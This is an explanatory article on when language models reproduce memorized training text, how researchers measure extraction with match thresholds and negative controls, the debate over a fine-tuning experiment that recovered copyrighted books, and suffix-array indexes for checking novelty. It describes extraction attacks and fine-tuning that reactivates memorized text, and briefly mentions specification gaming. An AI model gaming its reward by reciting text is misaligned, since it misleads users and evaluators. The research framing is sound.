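# When language models answer requests for new writing with memorized text

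## Recalling text and writing new text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing documents. When people ask such models for new stories, tutorials, essays and research ideas, most of the wording they get back is new. Occasionally, though, the model reproduces a long passage from its training data.

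In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) sent several thousand everyday writing requests to commercial and open models. One request was for a tutorial on setting up a server with Nginx, a common program for serving web pages. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote a tutorial in which 1,024 consecutive characters matched text already on the web. The matching text was a configuration file, including the original section headings, nine options that an earlier author had switched off but left in place, and that author's comment "Dropping SSLv3, ref: POODLE", which explains why an insecure protocol is missing from the list of protocols.

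The user asked for a tutorial and got one that included a file written by someone else. This is not clearly a fault. A person learning Nginx needs the standard settings, and a tutorial with invented option names would not work. But a user who assumed the whole answer was new and published it would be republishing another person's text.

### How a text gets into a model

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token may be a whole word or part of one, so "jumps" can be split into "jump" and "s". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" are all reasonable continuations. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token and adds it to the text,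 and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other procedures draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when developers run the model over web pages, books and computer code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the goal as a sum of log-probabilities, which training tries to make as large as possible. With the sign reversed, the same sum is a loss, which training tries to make small:

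$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_0, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens of one training passage, and $P$ is the probability the model gave to the true token at position $t$. Each term is at least zero, and is zero only if the model put all its probability on the true token. A model with the lowest possible loss on a training passage would therefore continue that passage word for word. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) gives this as the reason models trained on next-token prediction are prone to memorization.

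A model's chance of reproducing a passage word for word rises steeply with the probability it gives each true token. At a probability of one half per token, random sampling has less than a one in a quadrillion chance of producing a particular 50-token passage. At 0.99, the chance is about 60%. Training also penalizes good paraphrases, since the loss goes up when the model favors "start" where the training text has "begin".

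Models do not memorize everything they train on, because the same weights have to predict every document, and most openings continue differently in different documents. After "she turned", a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each continuation a probability proportional to how often it occurred. But when a long, distinctive opening always leads into the same text, the best prediction is a single token. Licenses, stock configuration files and the first pages of famous novels are examples, and the web has many copies of them.

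Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab tested how repetition affects memorization. They took a partly trained model and continued its training along two branches, inserting a chosen sequence at regular intervals into the data for only one. The model needed a fair number of repetitions before it could recite the sequence. Later checkpoints (versions saved further on in training) memorized more of the inserted text than earlier ones. Memorization seems to increase with general skill at language, so better models may not memorize less.

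A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and is not very good at answering requests. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on prompts paired with suitable responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces a complete answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the reward commonly comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a fixed rule that checks the output against a reference answer.

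Neither kind of reward measures whether text is new unless a developer builds that in. A person comparing two Nginx tutorials will prefer the clear one that works, and will rarely be able to tell that a third of it appears verbatim on a web page. Existing text would then earn the same reward as equally good new text.

The later training also does not erase what pretraining put into the weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface. The fine-tuned model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training, although standard extraction methods seldom get such text from chat models.

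### Memorization, extraction and ordinary use

Cooper distinguishes memorization from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights hold that data in some form. Extraction occurs when the model outputs the memorized passage, verbatim or nearly so, at enough length to rule out chance.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) demonstrate memorization by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and using greedy decoding. At each step one token had a very high probability, and the output was the text of the first Harry Potter book. They compare this to a loaded die that lands on 3 in 95% of throws, so the result is predictable even though other results are possible.

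OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of their training data and that ChatGPT does not "copy and paste" from it, much as a teacher explains a subject without reciting the textbook. This is fair as a description of how the models store information, since their weights don't contain files of text, but it is too strong as a description of their output. When Aerni and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a tutorial on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, 605 consecutive characters of the code in the answer matched text on the web.

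A failed attempt to extract a text from a model does not show that the text isn't memorized in its weights. Testers may never find the right prompt, or a filter in the finished product may block the passage.

A match does not always show memorization. Cooper gives the example of telling a chatbot "Repeat after me", followed by a line from a novel. The chatbot returns the line because it was in the prompt. The Stanford AI Lab group found that an open model, Pythia 6.9B, completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in a document that occurred once in the training data. An earlier checkpoint, from before training had reached that document, produced the same completion, so general knowledge of medical abbreviations was enough to complete the list without memorizing the document.

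*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for every claim of extraction to rest on a negative control, which is a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

Most extraction studies deliberately try to get a model to produce memorized text, often by giving it the opening of a training document. In the Nginx tutorial example, the model reproduced training text verbatim in response to an ordinary request that wasn't designed to extract it. Aerni and colleagues call this non-adversarial reproduction.

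Language models can reproduce training data much more often when prompted with training text than with ordinary sentences. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested both kinds of prompt on three models whose training data is public. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, as in an extraction attack, 9% to 14% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. With ordinary sentences, the figure stayed below 3%. These were base models, without instruction tuning, so the percentages are weak evidence about chat products. But the difference shows that the result of an attack is a poor guide to everyday use.

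A model can start recalling memorized text even when the user has supplied no opening, probably because each token it recalls becomes part of the context for the next one. The Stanford AI Lab group studied how a model completes the first sentence of Harry Potter with "thank you very much" and found that the token "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had itself just produced. In a tutorial, a few standard lines at the top of a configuration file could serve as the opening, and the rest of the file would follow. Aerni and colleagues could not test this because they had only Claude's outputs.

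### When recall is what the user wanted

A model that recalled nothing would be useless. It has to produce "Paris is the capital of France" on demand, and it needs stock phrases such as "to the best of my understanding" to sound fluent. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that models can memorize verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, and writing styles, among other things, and they find uses for all of these. Verbatim memory lets a model quote, and memory for algorithms lets it write a standard sorting routine without having to devise one.

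This problem is specific to generative requests, which are most naturally read as asking for text or ideas that did not exist before. Exact recall is correct when a user asks for the words of a Shakespeare sonnet, but not when the user asks for a new sonnet. Other requests call for new writing that can include recalled material. A news article, for example, may contain a real quotation if it credits the right person. When Aerni and colleagues asked for an article on the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accurately reproduced a sentence from the company's founding statement but wrongly attributed it to Elon Musk.

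One practical way to judge these mixed cases is to ask how much of the requested work would remain without the recalled passage. Without the configuration file, the Nginx tutorial might lose one example but keep its explanations. A short story that is 90% an existing story would have almost nothing left. The answer will sometimes differ for parts of the same passage. Any correct Nginx configuration file has to use Nginx's names for its settings, but the model didn't have to repeat a stranger's remark about POODLE.

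Style raises a similar difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model trained on enough 19th-century Romantic poetry can produce new material in a similar style. Such a model imitates the poems' habits of vocabulary, rhythm or layout without reproducing their wording. Hartmann and colleagues place imitation and reproduction on a scale of generalization, where repeating a specific fact from the training data requires none, mimicking someone's style requires some, and writing a new creative story requires a great deal. They concede that nobody has found a clear line between memorization and generalization.

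A model asked to imitate a style may copy existing text instead. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models before and after fine-tuning on public-domain works in English and Dutch. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers shared almost no exact wording with these works, but afterward nearly all the answers were exact or near-exact copies of passages from them.

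Changing the details of a request does not always stop a model from reciting memorized text either. When the Stanford AI Lab group altered the Harry Potter opening to introduce a Mr. and Mrs. Slytherin of number twenty-one, the model still continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very much", so a writer who wanted a parody would have got the original's words.

### Who has to check, and in what order

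Writers risk publishing someone else's sentences as their own. Programmers may use code whose license they have never read, and researchers may spend months on a proposal that already exists in print. People who evaluate models may mistake a recited story for a creative one and give the model a higher score. Developers also face legal risks. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics in a model's output infringed copyright.

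It makes sense to measure how often a model copies only after choosing a test for copying, because the rate depends on how long a match has to be before it counts and on which body of text is searched. The measurement should use requests like the ones the model's users really make. A search for matching words will miss a borrowed plot or research idea in fresh wording, so ideas need a separate check.

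The next thing to try is instructing the model to write original text. If it then stops copying, the problem may lie in how people phrase their requests. If it keeps copying, the cause is deeper. It could be, for example, leftover memorization or specification gaming, in which unintended behavior scores well on the evaluation applied to it. The remedy depends on the kind of failure. A filter on the output can stop a known passage from reaching the user but leaves it in the weights. If the reward favors recited answers, the developer will have to change the reward.

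## How long a match must be to show copying

Any two long English texts share some short phrases, so finding "at the end of the day" in both a model's story and a published novel doesn't show that the model copied the novel. A whole shared page, though, would be very hard to explain without copying. Researchers have to choose a minimum match length between a phrase and a page. Depending on their choice, the same outputs can seem to contain most of a book or only a small part of it.

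### The 50-token test

In most studies of extraction, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a document in the training data and gives the model the first 50, the prefix. The model continues the text by greedy decoding. If its next 50 tokens exactly match the document's next 50, the suffix, the researcher counts the passage as extracted. This test suits base models better than chatbots. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard measure both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

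Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, or two ordinary sentences. Cooper calls this length the field's minimum for a claim of extraction. A minimum is necessary because a model that is good at English can often correctly predict the next word in a passage it has never seen, but is much less likely to do so many times in a row.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model guesses each word of an unseen passage correctly with probability 1/2. It will then get five words in a row right once in 32 attempts. That may sound rare, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is

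$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{100} \approx 0.96$$

If a model that hasn't memorized a passage has a 1 in 2 chance of getting each word right, its chance of matching 37 words in a single attempt is $1/2^{37}$, or about one in 137 billion. With 100 attempts, the chance is still only about one in 1.4 billion. The chance of matching five words is 1 in 32, so a tester who generates a lot of text and looks for five-word matches will find them whether or not the model has memorized anything. Some studies of everyday use count runs of 50 characters, which is only eight to ten words and a much looser test than 37 words.

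Some words are easier to guess than others. If a model that hasn't memorized a passage has a 90% chance of getting each word right, it will produce 37 in a row about 2% of the time. Lists of months, price tables and standard legal notices can be even more predictable. Another predictable text was the list of medical abbreviations that Pythia completed before its training had reached the document. A 37-word match is therefore strong evidence of memorization if it comes from the middle of a novel, but may be no evidence if it comes from an alphabetical list.

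In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much the length of a match matters. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data. As a negative control, they used another 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, which the model could not have memorized because its training data ended earlier. Given a 50-token prefix, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. They estimated a false-positive rate of 1.84% from the 2024 passages. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not evidence of memorization.

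With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. The 0.04% is an overestimate because it comes from one control passage that turned out to be in the training data.

### Measuring the chance of a copy

The products people use seldom rely on greedy decoding, so a passage may come out on some attempts and not on others. Probabilistic extraction measures how often it would. For a training passage $z$ of 100 tokens, the probability that the model produces the exact suffix after the prefix is

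$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability of each true token under the chosen decoding procedure. The researcher doesn't need to generate anything to work this out. One pass of the model over the known passage gives all 50 probabilities, and multiplying them gives $p_z$.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, meaning that the exact suffix would appear on average at least once in 1,000 attempts. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because even a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would have a $p_z$ of only about 0.5%. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 30B had a $p_z$ of about 35%, so a user who supplied the prefix would get the exact continuation about once in three tries.

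They applied the measure to 200 books and 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. In each book, they tested a 100-token window starting every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that lay in at least one extracted suffix. Every match counted in this share is 50 tokens long, which matters when comparing it with other measures of how much of a book a model has memorized.

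The results varied enormously between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. With a threshold of 1% for $p_z$, extracted suffixes covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. A low average across a collection therefore doesn't rule out extensive memorization of a particular famous text. The problem isn't limited to models with public weights, since Cooper reports that some commercial models have also memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted text.

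Exact matching misses copies with small changes. If a model alters one token in the middle of a 50-token passage, neither half is long enough to count, although a reader would still recognize the copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allow for such changes in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* by using edit distance, the smallest number of token replacements, insertions or deletions needed to turn the output into the original. An output within a fixed distance, such as five edits in 50 tokens, counts as a near-verbatim match.

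Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage of *The Great Gatsby* word for word. Its greedy continuation differed slightly from the original, so the standard test would have recorded a failure. Adding the probabilities of three continuations that were all close to the original gives at least a 35.8% chance of a recognizable copy.

Adding up the probabilities of all near copies in this way is not feasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. A model that has memorized a passage should give high probability to the original and its near copies, so the search tends to keep them. The sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the true total.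 On OLMo 2 32B, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% with near-verbatim matching.

### Comparison with unseen text

The 0.1% threshold for $p_z$ was a judgment, and Cooper and colleagues checked it with two negative controls. They ran the same test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. They also ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. No passage reached the threshold except copyright notices and well-known quotations, which appear in many other places. In one of the new books, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the highest probability for any other passage was 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

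So the threshold was far stricter than it had to be for novels. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces the judgment with a calculation. The researcher first measures the same score, such as $p_z$, for $N$ control passages that the model cannot have memorized. For a passage $s$ under suspicion, the researcher then computes

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

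A small $\hat{p}$ means that few unseen passages score as high as the suspected one. With 5,000 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, the suspected passage must score above the fifth-highest control. With 99 controls, a passage that scores above all of them supports a claim only at the 1% level. These error rates hold only if the controls resemble the suspected passages in source, format and length, and the researcher prompts the model in the same way for both.

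This calculation also explains why longer suffixes make a better test, even though the model completes fewer of them. A 10-token suffix is often so predictable that the model had to give it a probability of 0.95 for a training passage to stand out from the controls. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of about nine in a million was enough. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues identified 2.64% of the Wikipedia passages as memorized when they used 50-token suffixes, but only 1.06% when they used 10-token ones.

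A negative control can also show that a method doesn't distinguish memorized text from other text. Some researchers have searched for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and have treated success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to output the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. They then got the same model to output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the search's success isn't evidence that it did.

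For books, the researchers paired four titles in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors and set each pair's threshold at the highest score in the newer book. They first had to remove old material from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had certainly seen. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, another of the four training books.

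A user would never see most of that text. Someone sending a thousand requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing a passage whose probability is $10^{-21}$. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that comes out word for word falls from 68.5% to 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that both stand out from the controls and would appear within a realistic number of attempts. The 12.3% figure is the relevant one for someone worried about copies in ordinary output, though it applies only when the user first types in 50 tokens of the book.

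### The plot-summary experiment

A dispute about a more alarming result centers on how long a match must be. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that they had left out of the fine-tuning. The prompts contained no long extracts from these books, so a model that produced one must have learned the text during earlier training.

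Their main measure was coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within a run of at least five words that also appeared in the model's outputs. They collected 100 outputs for each passage and pooled the matches. For some books the fine-tuned models reached 85–90% coverage, and the longest single span was over 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage, and its longest span was 26 words.

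Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by other authors. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the models were not simply learning the style of the author they were tested on. This coverage was higher than the 35.2% they found when they fine-tuned and tested the models on the same author. The choice of books is a likely reason. The 51 included *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage tended to be higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads.

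The other comparison changed the kind of text used for fine-tuning and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories produced much lower coverage and few long spans. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on real literature reactivates the models' memory of books from their original training.

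In a critique from September 2026, Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring back memorized text and that the long spans are real, but objects to the coverage figures. The five-word minimum for a match is far below the usual 37, and the experiment gave the models many chances to match five words by accident. A book of 300 passages yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, and a phrase from any output could match anywhere in the book. If the phrase occurred six times in the book, all six places counted as covered. The software also split "don't" into two words, so some matches had fewer than five words.

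Pooling short matches makes this worse, because each one is weak evidence of memorization and a large number of them is no better unless the researcher knows how many would occur without memorization. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to expand. Cooper is not neutral here, having helped to develop both the 37-word standard and a competing measure of book coverage, but the argument about short matches doesn't depend on who makes it.

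Cooper's other main objection is prompt leakage, in which the prompt supplies the words the researcher later counts as memorized. The summaries used as prompts were about half as long as the passages, kept the events in order and often contained exact phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues removed runs of five or more words that appeared in both the prompt and the match, but this doesn't catch words that the model has rearranged. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" from that summary. If the book contained the same eight words, they would count as memorized.

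Liu and colleagues could have shown how much these two problems mattered by adding a negative control, running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training and reporting the coverage. Fine-tuning the models on machine-written stories was no substitute, because the models had probably already seen the book under test.

That comparison provides some of the best evidence against the coverage measure. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest span stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues had described this result as "near-zero extraction", and their abstract on the ICML 2026 website still does. But if 19.4% coverage is close to zero in a control, it can't also mean that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

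### What the revised figures show

Liu and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate reply. The current version of their paper doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it contains material that bears on it, including the distribution of match lengths that Cooper had found missing. Each covered word belongs to the longest match that includes it:

| Length of match | Share of covered words, other authors' books | Share of covered words, same author's books |
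|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

More than three-quarters of the covered words in the table are in matches of fewer than 10 words, which is evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that the coverage does not come from short generic matches. They cite the 5.6% to support that claim. The usual 37-word minimum falls inside the 20–49 band, so between 5.6% and 11.7% of the covered words in other authors' books are in matches long enough to meet it. Average coverage is 48.5%, so those words make up roughly 3% to 6% of a typical book. For books by the same author, the figure is about 1%.

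The new version also gives two estimates of how much coverage arises by chance. When the researchers compared pairs of unrelated books directly, one book covered 0.9% of the other on average. When they compared a book with the outputs that a fine-tuned model had written for a different book, average coverage was 11.1%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% when working from summaries of the right books. That is below the second chance estimate, so it is not evidence of memorization.

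These comparisons help account for accidental matches but not for wording leaked by the prompts, because the outputs came from summaries of a book other than the one compared. The gap between 11.1% and the main results could therefore include both memorized text and rearranged summaries, in unknown proportions.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether summaries that shared more words with the original passage led to more extraction. They found almost no correlation across 73,170 combinations of passage and model. However, they measured extraction by the longest match for each passage. Their result is good evidence that leakage did not produce the long spans, but Cooper had never suggested that it did. They did not test whether leakage produced the short matches, which make up most of the coverage.

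The long spans are still a serious finding. For *Coraline*, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book in GPT-4o's outputs, and for *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* they covered 43.6%. A model could not rebuild hundreds of consecutive words by luck from a summary half the length of the passage. A separate test on Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion, since the base model reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. Instruction tuning suppressed most of the copying, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought much of it back. Long stretches of some famous books are clearly in these models' weights, and ordinary safety training makes the models less likely to reproduce the text but does not remove it.

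That is a weaker claim than saying that 85–90% of a book can be extracted. The covered pieces are scattered through thousands of outputs and mixed with other text, so only someone who already has the book can pick them out and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost more than $11,000 for GPT-4o alone.

The long spans are also somewhat relevant to requests for new writing, because the prompts asked for an excerpt in an author's style and so read like such requests. The models sometimes reproduced a different part of the book from the one the prompt summarized, as in 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words. But these models had just been fine-tuned on examples where the correct answer was always the author's actual text, so the results give little evidence of how often an unmodified chatbot does the same.

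### When no original turns up

A search can also fail to find a match when the model has copied. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by training models from scratch. They collected the 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model on the rest.

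The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. One was the sentence in the Declaration of Independence that begins "We hold these truths to be self-evident", with "(and women)" added after "all men". Nothing in the remaining data matched that passage exactly, but the ordinary version must be one of the most widely copied texts in English. The researchers checked a random sample of the passages that the model could still complete and found close variants of every one in the remaining data. When they instead deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could complete only about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as price lists or counting in Roman numerals.

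Cooper and colleagues still accept extraction as evidence of memorization, even though a model can apparently produce text that was never in its training data. They think a model that has seen a near copy of a passage has, for practical purposes, seen the passage. They therefore count close variants as part of the training data and exclude them from their controls. The retraining results fit this view well, since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no case in which a model had completed a deleted passage by anything they would call creative generalization. Their suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum.

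An exact search can find nothing even when the model is reciting memorized text. This also affects scores such as n-novelty, which count the word sequences that are missing from a reference corpus. In the plot-summary experiment, Liu and colleagues searched two very large collections of web text for the longest spans their models had produced. An exact search failed to find about 90% of the spans longer than 150 words, but a search that ignored capitalization and punctuation missed only about 13%. The spans still missing may have come from whole books, since 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or another pirated library.

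### A rule for counting matches

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can use the comparison with control passages described above. Most people have only the finished text and something to search. For them, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Treat a match as evidence of copying in its own right only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. Ignore capitalization and punctuation, and allow a few changed words. A shorter match is a reason to look more closely at the surrounding text. A long match in a list, a standard notice or a table may still be mere predictability.
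2. Remove whatever the prompt supplied. Delete exact overlaps first, then read the remaining short matches for names, unusual words and sequences of events that came from the prompt. These can account for an entire six-word match, but hardly for one of 60 words.
3. Run a negative control. Make the same kind of request, and search for matches in the same amount of similar text published after the model's training data ended. Take out quotations from older works, and use the same minimum length and the same allowance for changed words. Any matches that remain show how many to expect without memorization.
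4. Report how many words fall in matches of each length, along with the longest match and the number of outputs searched. A single percentage that includes short matches means very little until the reader knows what the negative control scored.

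## Scoring how new a text is against a training corpus

Finding a long match requires searching the model's training text, which for OLMo 2 32B is about 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading through all of it for every phrase in a story would take far too long, so researchers build an index once and search that. They can use the index to find single matches and to score a whole text by how much of its wording is new.

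### How the indexes work

A simple index would be a table of every n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) and how often it occurs, but such tables grow almost exponentially with n. Liu, Min and colleagues point out in *Infini-gram* (2024) that the table of five-token runs for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes.

The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array, which can find runs of text of any length. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, they are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array stores only their starting positions: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The first four suffixes begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. To find where that block starts and ends, the program looks in the middle of the list, rules out half of it and repeats with the rest. Because each step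 halves the list, doubling the corpus adds only about one step.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use the same kind of index to highlight the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. From each position in the answer, the program looks up all the remaining text in a sorted list of the training data's suffixes. The full text almost never occurs there, but the suffix that shares the longest opening with it must be right before or after the place where it would go, so one lookup per position is enough. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens through all 4.6 trillion training tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

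*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) uses a different index, a compacted directed acyclic word graph. This is a network of states joined by arrows, in which every string in the corpus is a path from the starting state. The program reads a new text one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. If there is none, it drops tokens from the beginning of the current match until it can continue. The search time depends on the length of the new text, not the size of the corpus, but the graph takes about four times as much space as a suffix array.

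An FM-index saves space by compressing the text and the index together. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one that is 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix array, but searches are slower.

| Index | Storage | Time to build | Time to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 7 bytes per token | About 2 days on one machine for 1.4 trillion tokens | Under 20 milliseconds to count an n-gram |
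| Word graph (Rusty-DAWG) | 29 bytes per token | 24 hours on 30 machines for 334 billion tokens | 1 second for 100 to 1,000 tokens of new text |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 0.44 bytes per byte of text | 50 days on one machine for 46 terabytes of text | 0.4 to 25 seconds to count a string |

Most people will not need to build an index, because infini-gram and infini-gram mini have public search pages for several large corpora.

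### Two scores from one search

The n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the reference corpus. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it with the corpus `hello$world$` and the new text "lloyd", where each character is a token and the dollar sign marks the end of a document.

| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Not in the corpus | n-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
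| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

The original paper's formal definition mistakenly gives the share of n-grams that *do* occur in the corpus, and the caption of its main chart is also reversed. The abstract, the worked example and the results all use the definition given here.

Their other score, the non-novel suffix length, is the length of the longest string ending at each position that also occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd" the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The third is 3 because "llo" is in the corpus word "hello", and the fourth is 0 because the corpus has no "y". The mean is 1.4 and the maximum is 3.

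These lengths are enough to calculate n-novelty for every n. An n-gram is new exactly when the suffix length at its last token is less than n. The first n − 1 positions come too early to end an n-gram, so they have to be subtracted:

$$\text{n-novelty} = \frac{(\text{number of positions with suffix length below } n) - (n-1)}{(\text{number of tokens}) - (n-1)}$$

For n = 3, four of the five lengths are below 3, which gives (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3, as in the table.

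### From GPT-2 to Pythia

*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this kind. It used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare text from four models, the most advanced being OpenAI's GPT-2, with human text from each model's test set. The models' text was less novel than the human text in small structures, such as short word sequences, but at least as novel in larger ones, such as the structure of whole sentences. Even so, some outputs repeated more than 1,000 consecutive words of training text.

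The largest training set in the earlier comparison was 40 gigabytes, small enough to search without a special index. Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection about 30 times as large. They generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens from each model, without a prompt.

They first needed human text for comparison, and the Pile's own held-out documents turned out to be unsuitable. A quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% were in it from beginning to end. Merrill and colleagues used a simple bound to check that chance could not explain this. Suppose that in independently written text at least a share $r$ of the tokens are uncertain, meaning that no single continuation has a probability above $q$. A particular n-gram then turns up at a particular place with a probability of at most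 $q^{rn}$. A corpus of $|C|$ tokens contains at most $|C|$ different n-grams, so

$$\text{expected n-novelty} \geq 1 - |C|\,q^{rn}$$

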